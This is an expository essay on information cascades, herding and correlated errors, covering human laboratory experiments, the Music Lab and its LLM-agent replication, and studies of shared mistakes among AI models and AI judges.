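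All these calculations assume that the listener knows what each person saw. In practice, listeners often hear from someone who has already combined several opinions, and they don't know where those opinions came from. Pilditch and colleagues (2025) add a third friend, Danny, who listens to Alex and Jessie and then makes his own prediction, which is the only one the listener hears. They show that a Bayesian network, the standard tool for such problems, can't determine how much less Danny's report should count if Alex and Jessie used the same weather report. An analyst must first specify how Danny responds to their reports, and if he responds the same way whether or not they shared a weather report, the network gives the same answer in both cases. Larger social networks are even harder to analyse, because nobody knows all the links and people often pass opinions back and forth.

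### Do people discount for shared sources?

Many people don't discount shared information when they have to work out the overlap themselves. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), the economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann asked participants to estimate a hidden number from four reports. The first report was a noisy estimate of the number, and each of the other three was an average of that first estimate and a new one. Averaging the four reports gives the first estimate 62.5% of the weight, when it should get only 25%. Participants could have recovered the separate estimates with simple arithmetic, and some did, but many treated the reports as independent.

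Enke and Zimmermann found that most participants could do the arithmetic, but many didn't notice they needed to. Drawing their attention to the overlap substantially changed their estimates.

*The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), by Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil, found similar neglect with news articles about a country's economic prospects. Participants read several articles supporting one view and a single article opposing it. They were about as confident in the majority view when its articles all relied on one original source as when each relied on a different one.

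Participants' responses may have been reasonable, because four different sources could still have relied on the same data. *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus* (2022), by Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes, tested this explanation. The illusion appeared when it was unclear whether the original sources were independent. When the researchers emphasised that they were, participants gave more weight to several independent sources than to one source repeated. This suggests that people can discount repeated claims, but that listing citations may not be enough to prompt them to do so.

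Other experiments also suggest that whether people discount dependent opinions varies with the kind of dependence and how it is presented. *Social influence and informational independence* cites one earlier study in which participants valued dependent opinions less and another in which they didn't. Mercier and Miton, in *Utilizing simple cues to informational dependency*, propose that people respond to signs of dependence that were common and reliable during human evolution, and overlook others. Participants in their first three experiments used some simple cues appropriately. Reviewing earlier experiments, Pilditch and colleagues (2025) report that people tend to miss the overlap when sources use the same evidence, but do better when the sources have similar training or backgrounds. This is worrying for anyone comparing forecasters, because forecasters often read the same data.

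Richardson and Keil, in *Does informational independence always matter?*, found that children expected a small group's discussion to be more accurate than ten times as many independent informants. This preference for dependent opinions isn't necessarily an error, because members of a group can catch each other's mistakes.

People can also discount too much when they know about the dependence. In the plane crash experiment, Pilditch and colleagues (2018) told 200 American adults whether Bailey had seen Campbell's report. Participants estimated how seeing it would affect her error rate, then judged at each stage whether her having seen it made the case for sabotage stronger or weaker. The researchers compared these judgments with what each participant's own estimates implied.

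When the two experts agreed, 46% of participants gave the answer that their own estimates implied, more than the third or so expected from guessing among the three options. The figure was 34% when participants had heard only from Bailey and 36% when the experts disagreed, no better than guessing. Participants tended to prefer the independent report even when their own estimates favoured the dependent one. They also changed their probabilities too little in response to the reports in general, so they were not simply too suspicious of dependence.

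A typical participant would have lost little by always preferring independence. The median estimates were that Bailey would make mistakes 15% of the time after seeing a correct report and 36% after an incorrect one. Someone who gave both answers should consider sabotage only slightly more likely if Bailey had seen the report, at 81% instead of 80% when she alone has reported, and 52% instead of 50% when Campbell disagrees.

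## Why do capable forecasters copy, and what does it do to a group's accuracy?

Capable forecasters have two good reasons to copy. Other people's forecasts reflect evidence they lack, and being wrong along with others usually harms a reputation less than being wrong alone. Copying for either reason can benefit the individual but leave the group less accurate than it could have been.

### How a cascade starts

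Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that people who reason perfectly can still ignore their own evidence. In their model, people take turns choosing between two options. Each person has one private piece of evidence, as reliable as anyone else's, and sees the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them.

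To apply the model to forecasting, suppose a group answers a yes/no question. Both answers are equally likely beforehand, each person's evidence is right 70% of the time, and the true answer is yes. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later survey (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), calls the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol.

Ann has only her own evidence, so she gives the answer it favours and is right 70% of the time.

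Bob can infer Ann's evidence from her answer. If his evidence agrees with hers, he gives the same answer. If it disagrees, the two pieces cancel out and he tosses a coin. They therefore both say yes 59.5% of the time, both say no 19.5% of the time, and differ 21% of the time.

If Ann and Bob both say yes, Carol knows that Ann had evidence for yes and that Bob probably did too, though he may have tossed a coin. Their answers make yes about 75% likely. If Carol's own evidence favours no, the chance falls only to 57%, so she still says yes. She would have said yes whatever her evidence was, so the fourth person learns nothing from her answer. That leaves the fourth person in the same position as Carol, so they also say yes, as does everyone after them, in what is called an information cascade. If Ann and Bob had both said no, a cascade would have started in the other direction.

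If Ann and Bob differ, their evidence cancels out and Carol starts afresh, as Ann did. The chance that ten people pass without starting a cascade is only about 1 in 2,400. If *p* is the reliability of each person's evidence, the chance that the group settles on the right answer is

*p*(*p* + 1) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²)).

With *p* at 0.7, the group settles on the right answer about 75% of the time and otherwise on the wrong one. Three people who showed each other their evidence and followed the majority would be right 78% of the time, and eleven would be right 92% of the time. Even when a thousand people in a cascade agree, an outsider should be no more than 75% confident in their answer.

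Copying wastes more information when each person's evidence is weak. If each person's evidence is right 51% of the time, a cascade is right 51.3% of the time, whereas a thousand people who pooled their evidence would be right about 74% of the time.

Banerjee (1992) independently reached a similar conclusion in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and illustrated it with two neighbouring restaurants. Restaurant A starts with a 51% chance of being better than B, and 100 people arrive in turn, each with equally reliable private evidence. The evidence favours B for 99 of them, but the one person whose evidence favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second person's evidence cancels out the first person's, leaving only the 51%, so she chooses A too. Everyone after her does the same, although their combined evidence makes it almost certain that B is better.

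If the second person had followed her own evidence, the third would have chosen B and so would everyone else. Copying was the right decision for her, but it hid useful evidence from the people who chose after her. Banerjee shows that a group may therefore do better if its first few members have to choose without seeing each other's choices.

### What cascades do to track records

Someone's score in a cascade depends more on their place in line than on their ability. Suppose the group in the first example answers many questions, always in the same order:

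| Place in line | Chance of being right | Chance that their own evidence matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 70% | 100% |
| 3rd and 4th | 74.2% | 21% |
| 5th and 6th | 75.1% | 4.4% |
| 20th | 75.3% | almost 0 |

Anyone as far back as the twentieth person does best to follow the others if their own evidence is less than about 75% reliable. They will then be right about 75% of the time, even if their own evidence is no better than a coin toss. A forecaster whose own evidence is right 70% of the time and one whose evidence is right 55% of the time are therefore equally likely to get a good score there (a likelihood ratio of 1), and they will miss the same questions.

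Ann's record is the only one based solely on the forecaster's own judgment, and she and Bob have the lowest expected scores. A league table would tend to rank them below people who contributed nothing. Real forecasters rarely answer in a fixed order, so most records mix early forecasts that reveal something about the forecaster with late ones that don't.

Putting a better forecaster first can make the group less accurate. If Ann goes first and her evidence is right 71% of the time, while everyone else's is right 70% of the time, Bob should follow her even when his own evidence disagrees. So should everyone after him, and the whole group is then right 71% of the time instead of 75%. According to the 2021 survey, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, which stopped junior judges from just following their seniors.

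### What prevents or ends a cascade

Cascades are less likely when forecasters report probabilities. Ann would say 0.7, and Bob would say 0.84 if his evidence agreed with hers or 0.5 if it didn't. If Bob said 0.84 and Carol's evidence favoured no, she would say 0.7, so the fourth person could tell what her evidence was. According to the survey, no cascade occurs if people's actions always respond to their private evidence. If everyone reported honest and exact probabilities, the group's forecast would move closer and closer to the truth.

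Late forecasters' scores would still be a poor measure of their ability, since their forecasts would rest mostly on other people's evidence. But an observer could see what each person had added. Carol's move from 0.84 to 0.7, for example, reveals evidence that a plain "yes" would have hidden. Inferring what each person added works only if everyone understands how much evidence earlier forecasts already contain, but the experiments on shared sources suggest that people often count the same evidence twice.

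A finer scale of answers doesn't always prevent herding. In Banerjee's full model, people can choose any point on a line, but only those who choose exactly the right point receive a reward. They gain nothing by moving partway from someone else's choice towards their own evidence, so a herd can still form around a wrong answer.

Letting people see the evidence behind earlier forecasts also solves the problem. Even someone who goes along with the majority then adds their evidence to what everyone can see, and enough opposing evidence will eventually change the majority's view.

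Unusually strong private evidence can also break a cascade. If a latecomer's evidence is right 80% of the time and favours no, the chance of yes falls from 75% to 43%, so the latecomer says no. Anyone who knows how good the latecomer's evidence is should take that answer into account.

Cascades break easily because they rest on little evidence, however many people have joined. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a piece of public evidence slightly weaker than one person's private evidence can break one. In one of their calculations, private evidence is right 75% of the time, and without public announcements the 1,000th person has an 81% chance of being in a correct cascade. That chance rises to 86% with an average of one piece of public evidence along the way, and to 98% with an average of ten.

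However, if public evidence appears before Ann answers and is slightly more reliable than private evidence, everyone should follow it, and nobody's answer reveals their own evidence. The group might have been more accurate without the public evidence.

Forecasters who overrate their own evidence can help the others. Suppose everyone who sees evenly balanced evidence goes with their own piece of it instead of tossing a coin. Bob is still right 70% of the time, but others can now always tell his evidence from his answer. A cascade then starts only when two people's evidence actually agrees, so the group settles on the right answer 84% of the time instead of 75%.

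### Copying to protect a reputation

People in a cascade copy because they want to be right. Forecasters whose careers depend on seeming able may copy even when it doesn't make them more accurate. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in the two-manager model described earlier, attribute this partly to shared blame. Able managers tend to have the same useful information, so when two managers make the same mistake, an employer may conclude that the information was misleading and that any able manager would have been wrong, an excuse that isn't available to a manager who is wrong alone.

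Banerjee adds that managers in this model can't tell whether their own information is worthless, which makes it easier for them to give up their own view.

Invented numbers show how strong the incentive can be. Suppose half of all forecasters are able. The able ones all see the same evidence, which is right 80% of the time, and the others toss coins without realising that their evidence is worthless. Two forecasters answer in turn, and a client takes both answers at face value. After learning the outcome, the client judges how likely the second forecaster is to be able:

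| Second forecaster | Agreed with the first | Disagreed with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Was right | 65% | 53% |
| Was wrong | 46% | 13% |

Agreeing with the first forecaster makes the second look better whatever the outcome. If the second forecaster's evidence contradicts the first forecaster's answer, the two are equally likely to be right. Copying therefore doesn't improve accuracy, but it raises the second forecaster's expected reputation from 33% to 56%. As with the two managers, clients who realize that forecasters copy for this reason will stop giving credit for agreement.

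The example relies on able forecasters seeing the same evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen re-examined the model and showed that managers can have a reason to imitate each other without that assumption. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) tested a direct reward for conformity in the laboratory, modelled on settings where people gain by matching others' reports, and observed substantial cascades.

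*The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) explains why a forecaster might announce a figure closer to the public information than their honest forecast. Suppose public information suggests that the economy will grow by 2%, a forecaster's private evidence suggests 4%, and both deserve equal weight. The honest forecast is 3%. If the forecaster announces 3%, clients who assume it is honest will infer that the private evidence pointed to 4%. But the forecaster expects growth of 3%, which would make that evidence look one point too high. If the forecaster announces 2.5% instead, clients will infer that the private evidence pointed to 3%, the growth the forecaster expects.

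Forecasters in this position therefore shift their forecasts towards what everyone already believes, even if nobody punishes them for standing out. Once clients allow for this, the bias disappears, but forecasts become less precise because forecasters can no longer convey their evidence exactly.

### Standing out to win a contest

A prize for the single best forecast has the opposite effect. Suppose a contest has one question, the lowest Brier score wins, and ten contestants all correctly give the event a 0.7 chance. An eleventh contestant who also says 0.7 can expect a one-eleventh share of the prize. One who says 0.71 has a 70% chance of winning outright, because they win if the event happens. Even saying 0.69 gives a 30% chance of winning outright, which is worth more than three times an equal share. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that forecasters in winner-take-all contests exaggerate their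 differences in this way.

Exaggeration makes individual forecasts less accurate, but it can improve the group's average. Suppose many forecasters face the growth question above, their private evidence averages 4%, and growth turns out to be 4%. Their honest forecasts average 3%, because each gives half the weight to the same public figure of 2%. The average moves closer to 4% if they all exaggerate their distance from that figure, but falls to 2.5% if they all shade their forecasts towards it to protect their reputations.

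Either incentive makes a track record harder to interpret. Shading hides differences between forecasters, and exaggeration adds differences unrelated to skill. To learn about a forecaster's own judgment, an observer therefore needs to know both how the forecasters scored and what they were competing for.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the cascade model with groups of six. Participants took turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters were using. Before guessing, each saw one ball drawn from that urn, and the ball pointed to the correct urn two-thirds of the time. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues report in *Self-correcting Information Cascades* that a cascade formed and lasted to the end in 64% of these sequences, and formed but broke in 27%. Participants whose own evidence contradicted a cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time.

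Six people are too few to show whether cascades last, so Goeree and colleagues ran longer sequences with students in California. In each sequence, 20 or 40 people guessed in turn, with evidence that was right five-ninths or two-thirds of the time. They earned $1 for a correct guess and 10 cents for a wrong one. A cascade formed in all 322 sequences, but the first one lasted to the end in only 25. In sequences of 40 people with the weaker evidence, an average of more than seven cascades formed.

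In 84% of cases, people who broke a cascade had evidence of their own that contradicted it, so their guesses gave useful information to those who followed. The next cascade was right about 21% of the time after a wrong one broke, but wrong less than 6% of the time after a right one broke, so later cascades were more often right than earlier ones.

When their evidence was evenly balanced, 85% of participants followed their own piece. In the 70% example above, this habit alone would raise the group's chance of settling on the right answer from 75% to 81%.

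Such independence is often a mistake for the individual. In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Weizsäcker (2010) combined 13 experiments of this kind to work out when following others was the better choice. When participants would have done better to go against their own evidence, most didn't. The average participant went against it only if the odds that it was wrong were better than 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough. In an earlier version of the analysis, participants in these situations earned 53% of what they could have, little more than if they had chosen at random.

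If Ann and Bob both say yes and Carol's evidence favours no, the odds that her evidence is wrong are about 1.3 to 1. In the model, that is enough for her to join the cascade, but the average participant in these experiments would need better odds.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) commented on Weizsäcker's analysis in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*. They used the true reliability of the evidence to estimate what each choice was worth. They confirmed that participants fell short of the best strategy, but found that people learned from others much more successfully than Weizsäcker had estimated. The two analyses therefore differ on how much participants lost by trusting themselves too much.

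A forecaster who copies too little gets a lower score, but the group benefits because later forecasters see more evidence. Anyone judging the record also learns more about that forecaster's own judgment. These experiments probably overstate how often professional forecasters resist copying, since participants had no reputation to protect.

### The Music Lab

In the urn experiments, everyone knows how reliable each piece of evidence is. The Music Lab, an online experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), tested copying in a more natural setting. Participants could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download those they liked. The researchers assigned them to "worlds" that never influenced each other. In one world, participants could not see other people's choices. In eight others, they saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. A second experiment used the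 same design but listed songs in order of popularity.

When listeners could see download counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so. Success also became less predictable, because different songs took the lead in different worlds. Both effects were stronger when the most popular songs came first in the list. Someone who knew only one world might have credited the makers of its hit song with more talent than the song's results in the other worlds would justify.

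Later work on these data was more reassuring. Van de Rijt (2022) compared each song's popularity with its appeal, meaning its popularity in the world without counts, and found that the two matched more closely as people made more choices. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correlation between popularity and appeal rose from 0.63 in the first half of the experiment to 0.77 in the second when songs were in random order, and from 0.58 to 0.66 when they were in order of popularity. The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 worlds.

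The participants' own taste seems to have corrected some early accidents, much as private evidence did in the long urn experiments. However, taste has no right answer, so the Music Lab shows how far influence moved people from their independent choices but not whether it made them less accurate.

### Social influence and numerical estimates

Experiments that ask for numbers can measure accuracy directly, and two well-known ones seem to disagree. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about geography and crime. The students worked in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Between rounds, some saw nothing about other people's estimates, some saw the group's average, and others saw everyone's estimates. Seeing other people's estimates made the students' estimates more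 alike and the students more confident, but it didn't make the group as a whole more accurate.

In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested groups of 40 people online. In some groups, each person saw the estimates of a few neighbours, and everyone had the same number of neighbours, so nobody had more influence than anyone else. In others, one central person's estimate reached everybody. Participants made an estimate and then revised it twice. In the groups with equal influence, estimates became more alike and their average became more accurate.

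The average improved because people with accurate first estimates tended to revise them less. Suppose the true number is 100 and three people guess 90, 100 and 170, for an average of 120. If they all move halfway towards the average, they end up at 105, 110 and 145. Their guesses are less diverse, but the average is still 120. If the first two instead move only a tenth of the way while the third still moves halfway, they end up at 93, 102 and 145, and the average falls to about 113.

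The central person made the other groups less reliable. If everyone sees only the guess of 170, their estimates move towards 170 and the average gets worse. Becker and colleagues found that centralised groups improved when the central person's estimate pulled the average towards the truth, and got worse when it pulled it away.

In each experiment, influence reduced the differences between people's estimates. Its effect on the group's accuracy depends on who listens to whom and on whether the people who know most change their minds least. Whether or not the group improves, final estimates are a poor guide to individual ability. In the example where the average improves, the third person's error falls from 70 to 45 thanks to the other two, while the second person's rises from zero to 2. Their first estimates show much more clearly who knew the answer.

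### Herding among AI agents

AI agents increasingly see each other's output, so researchers have begun to test them in the same way. Hashemi and colleagues adapted the Music Lab for 13 AI models, with 168,480 agents in all. They generated 48 new songs and gave the agents titles and lyrics, but no sound. They also gave each agent a persona with demographic details and favourite genres. Each agent chose four titles, read the lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song.

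For each model, 1,440 agents made their choices without seeing any recommendation counts. In another 16 worlds of 720 agents, agents saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song. The songs appeared in random order in half of these worlds and with the most recommended first in the other half.

Hashemi and colleagues measured how far the counts shifted the agents' recommendations with a quantity called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

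*D* = Σ *pᵢ* log(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*),

where *pᵢ* is song *i*'s share of recommendations when agents see counts and *qᵢ* is its share when they don't. If nothing changes, *D* is zero. It grows faster than the shift itself. With two equally popular songs, a change to 60% and 40% gives a divergence of 0.02, and a change to 90% and 10% gives 0.37. The second shift is four times as large as the first, but its divergence is about 18 times as large.

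When songs were in random order, the models diverged on average about nine times as much as the human participants in the original Music Lab. When songs were in order of popularity, the models diverged about four times as much, though GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, more than eight times as much. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally herded less than the others. More capable models also tended to herd less, with a correlation of −0.85 between capability and divergence in the popularity-ordered worlds.

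Early accidents had lasting effects. For all 13 models, the first 30 agents' recommendations in the popularity-ordered worlds predicted songs' later popularity better than the songs' appeal did. The human worlds had moved back towards independent taste over time, but the AI worlds showed no consistent movement. Hashemi and colleagues point out that a longer run might have corrected the AI worlds.

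The comparison with people is rough because the original participants listened to the music, chose how many songs to try and downloaded those they liked. Differences between the tasks could explain some of the gap. The comparison among AI agents is much more reliable, because agents with and without counts used the same model and songs.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 AI social simulations, gives reason for caution about such experiments. It found that 91% of the simulations broke at least one of six rules for good design. One rule is that agents shouldn't be able to guess what the experiment is testing, yet when the auditors showed the instructions to six leading models, the models identified the purpose 65% of the time. A model that recognises a famous conformity test may conform because it is reproducing the known human result.

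The auditors also repeated an earlier herding experiment in which an agent answered a multiple-choice question after reading how many other agents had chosen each option. In their version, the agent learned the others' views through a round-table discussion instead. Herding weakened, and in some conditions disappeared. The odds that an agent changed its answer were about 1.5 times as high in the original design as in the discussion, equivalent to 30% of agents changing their answers in the original and 22% in the discussion.

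This result doesn't overturn the findings of Hashemi and colleagues. The auditors didn't repeat the Music Lab design, in which the counts come from the agents' own earlier choices rather than from a researcher who wrote them in advance. Their discussion format also changed other things besides the agents' awareness of the test. A majority is harder to notice in a conversation than in a table of votes, and that alone could reduce herding.

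The audit is mainly about whether AI agents can stand in for people. For judging AI forecasters, how the agents respond to the information they will actually see matters more. A forecasting agent is likely to see explicit numbers, such as a market price or a crowd average, so experiments that display counts come closer to its situation than a discussion does. But Hashemi and colleagues used the same model for all the agents in each world, so their results don't show whether a mixture of models would herd as much.

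## Do AI models from different developers make the same mistakes?

Consulting several AI models protects against mistakes only if the models don't all make the same ones. Models from different developers share mistakes far more often than they would by chance. Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from similarities between the models and how much from the questions.

### The warning from software engineering

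Software engineers once had similar hopes for separately written programs. Some safety-critical systems ran two programs for the same task and compared their outputs, on the assumption that both would rarely fail together. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. After each program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

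The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. One program from California failed on all 323 inputs where one from Virginia failed. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably have had none in common.

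Some students made the same geometry mistake, forgetting that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. Students also gave similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the task had been hardest. Knight and Leveson therefore suggested uneven difficulty as a possible cause of the shared mistakes, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's proof that errors coincide when some inputs are harder than others.

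In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents that write programs on their own. The agents used models from several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and wrote in three programming languages. Of the 48 programs that passed the initial tests, 27 never failed on the million inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 that would be expected if the programs failed independently. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many agents made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They measured the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that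 contains them.

One task could be unusual, so a broader test is more informative. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems from programming contests. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of shared failures with the number expected if each program's failures fell on random tests. If two programs each fail three of ten tests, chance produces 0.9 shared failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The average pair in the study was 2.04 standard deviations above chance, which in this example would mean about 2.3 shared failures. On tests with extreme or unusual inputs, the average rose to 3.39. Using different models helped only a little, as pairs from different models scored 0.36 lower on ordinary tests than pairs from the same model.

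This calculation assumes that every test is equally hard, as Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge. They analysed ordinary and unusual inputs separately, but difficulty can still vary within each group, so even unrelated programs would score somewhat above zero. But counting failed tests can also hide a shared mistake. The researchers inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but mostly for the same reason. They all relied on overall features of a grid, such as its dimensions, and ignored how its contents were laid out.

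### Choosing the same wrong answer

Two models that both miss a hard question may have gone wrong in different ways. If they also choose the same wrong answer, that is stronger evidence of a link. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random guessing |
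|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random guessing would produce less agreement on the Hugging Face questions because most of them have ten options instead of four. Nearly every pair of models agreed more than random guessing would predict. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed.

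Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. On HELM, the researchers' regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If three quarters of all wrong answers went to one tempting option and the rest were split evenly between the other two, two independent models would agree on 59% of the questions they both missed, which is almost the HELM figure. Accurate models may miss mainly the questions with the most tempting wrong options, and so agree more often without being more alike. A mistake in the answer key would also raise agreement, because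 models that gave the true answer would all be marked as making the same error.

Some wrong options seem to be much more tempting than others. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. On some, every model chose the same wrong answer, while on others only about 23% chose the most popular one, roughly what random guessing would produce.

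### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Agreement across all questions, whether the models answer them correctly or not, is harder to interpret because accurate models often agree even if they are independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to correct for this.

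CAPA first calculates the observed agreement between two models, *c*_obs. AI models can assign a probability to each option, so for each question CAPA uses the chance that both models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. If one model assigns two options probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other assigns them 0.6 and 0.4, that chance is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. The observed agreement is the average of these chances over all questions.

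The next step is to work out how often two independent models of the same quality would agree. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and suppose every question has *k* options. If the models spread the remaining probability evenly over the wrong options, the expected agreement is

*c*_exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)/(*k* − 1).

CAPA is then the excess agreement as a share of the largest possible excess:

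CAPA = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

CAPA is 0 when two models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 when they always agree. Two models that each give the right answer an average probability of 0.8 on four-option questions would agree 65.3% of the time if they were independent. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their CAPA is 0.28.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate groups had higher CAPA scores on both sets of questions. Kim and colleagues also found that accurate models share more errors.

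Shared mistakes can directly distort a track record when one AI model marks another's answers, because the marker counts a mistake as correct if it makes the same one. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, especially models from the same company. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%.

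Choosing models from different families reduces shared errors, but not by much. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) examined how 15 models judged whether claims were true, using simple classifiers to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in different-family pairs. With another type of classifier, this share was slightly higher for different-family pairs.

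How often two models are both wrong on the same question depends on their error rates as well as on the correlation between their errors. If two models have the same error rate *e* and an error correlation *ρ*, both are wrong on a share *e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*) of questions. With an error rate of 25%, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers this share from 13% to 11.1%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and reducing both models' error rate to 20% lowers it to 9.8%. Someone choosing a second model may therefore gain more from choosing a more accurate one than from choosing one from a different developer.

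### How much is due to question difficulty?

CAPA assumes that an independent model is equally likely to get every question right. The two forecasters described earlier had a 5% chance of error on half the questions and 45% on the other half. Only the questions' difficulty linked their errors, but their CAPA would be 0.21. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty didn't explain much of the trend.

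Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that difficulty can matter a great deal. They first ask how often independent models should agree. Any answer is a null model, and only agreement beyond what it predicts is evidence of monoculture, where models make the same mistakes.

Their null model applies item response theory, the method from exam research, to AI models. The probability that AI model *j* responds correctly to item *i* is

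Φ(*aᵢθⱼ* + *dᵢ*),

where *θⱼ* is the model's ability, *dᵢ* sets how easy the item is, *aᵢ* measures how well the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is a function that converts the total into a probability. Each answer option is a separate item. A model responds correctly by choosing the right option or rejecting a wrong one, so the calculation allows for tempting wrong answers as well as hard questions.

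After estimating these quantities, the researchers subtract the predicted probability from each actual result (1 if correct, 0 if not). They then check whether the differences still correlate between models.

In their first experiment, they applied this method to HELM and Hugging Face data like those used by Kim and colleagues. As with the earlier measures, they found strong excess correlation when they assumed that all questions were equally easy, but the excess shrank substantially when they let difficulty vary, and it became slightly negative for some pairs of models. Much of the apparent similarity could therefore arise because the same questions are hard for all the models.

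But the analysis has to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so its result depends on which models are included. Suppose ten copies of one model all miss a question. If the data contain no other models, the question looks almost impossible, and the ten misses are unsurprising. If the data also contain 30 unrelated models that got it right, the question looks fairly easy, and ten models missing it together looks suspicious.

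The second experiment showed this effect. The researchers trained 40 random forests, a type of model that combines many decision trees, to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. They expected the forests to make similar errors. When they analysed the forests alone, they found almost no excess correlation, because the method attributed the shared mistakes to difficult cases. The correlation appeared as they added other kinds of models, including 25 artificial ones for which every case was equally hard. OpenAI's models on HELM also seemed independent until the analysis included models from other companies.

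Allowing for question difficulty can thus hide monoculture when it is most severe. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain any pattern of agreement. If an analyst lets each question be hard for its own set of models, they will never find excess agreement, because any similarity between ten models can be attributed to the question being hard for those ten. An analyst therefore has to decide in advance which causes of agreement count as ordinary.

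The HELM results are therefore ambiguous. The models may be close to independent once difficulty is taken into account, or all so alike that the analysis can't detect the similarity. The Hugging Face data, which include a wider range of models, are clearer. When the researchers allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one, the models formed two clusters. These seemed to match the models' families and contributors, and didn't match strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that this leaderboard shows some monoculture. But clusters of related models are weaker evidence that models from unrelated developers have the same flaws.

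Someone deciding how much to trust two models that agree can use the raw rate of joint errors without knowing their cause, because a joint error does the same damage whether it comes from a hard question or from similar training. The cause matters more when deciding what to do about the errors. If the questions are simply hard, a model from another developer will probably miss them too, but if the two models share a flaw from training, a model trained differently might get them right.

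### Forecasting errors share an outcome

A study of forecasts seems to show even stronger dependence. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Spiro describes the three models as "a single oracle with noise" because their errors, measured as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), had an average correlation of 0.77 between models.

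This definition makes errors correlate even between independent forecasters, because the same outcome is subtracted from both forecasts. Suppose two people who have never met forecast the toss of a fair coin, and one gives heads a probability of 0.4 while the other gives it 0.6. Their errors are −0.6 and −0.4 if the coin lands heads, and 0.4 and 0.6 if it lands tails. Either way, both errors have the same sign, although the two people misjudged the coin in opposite directions.

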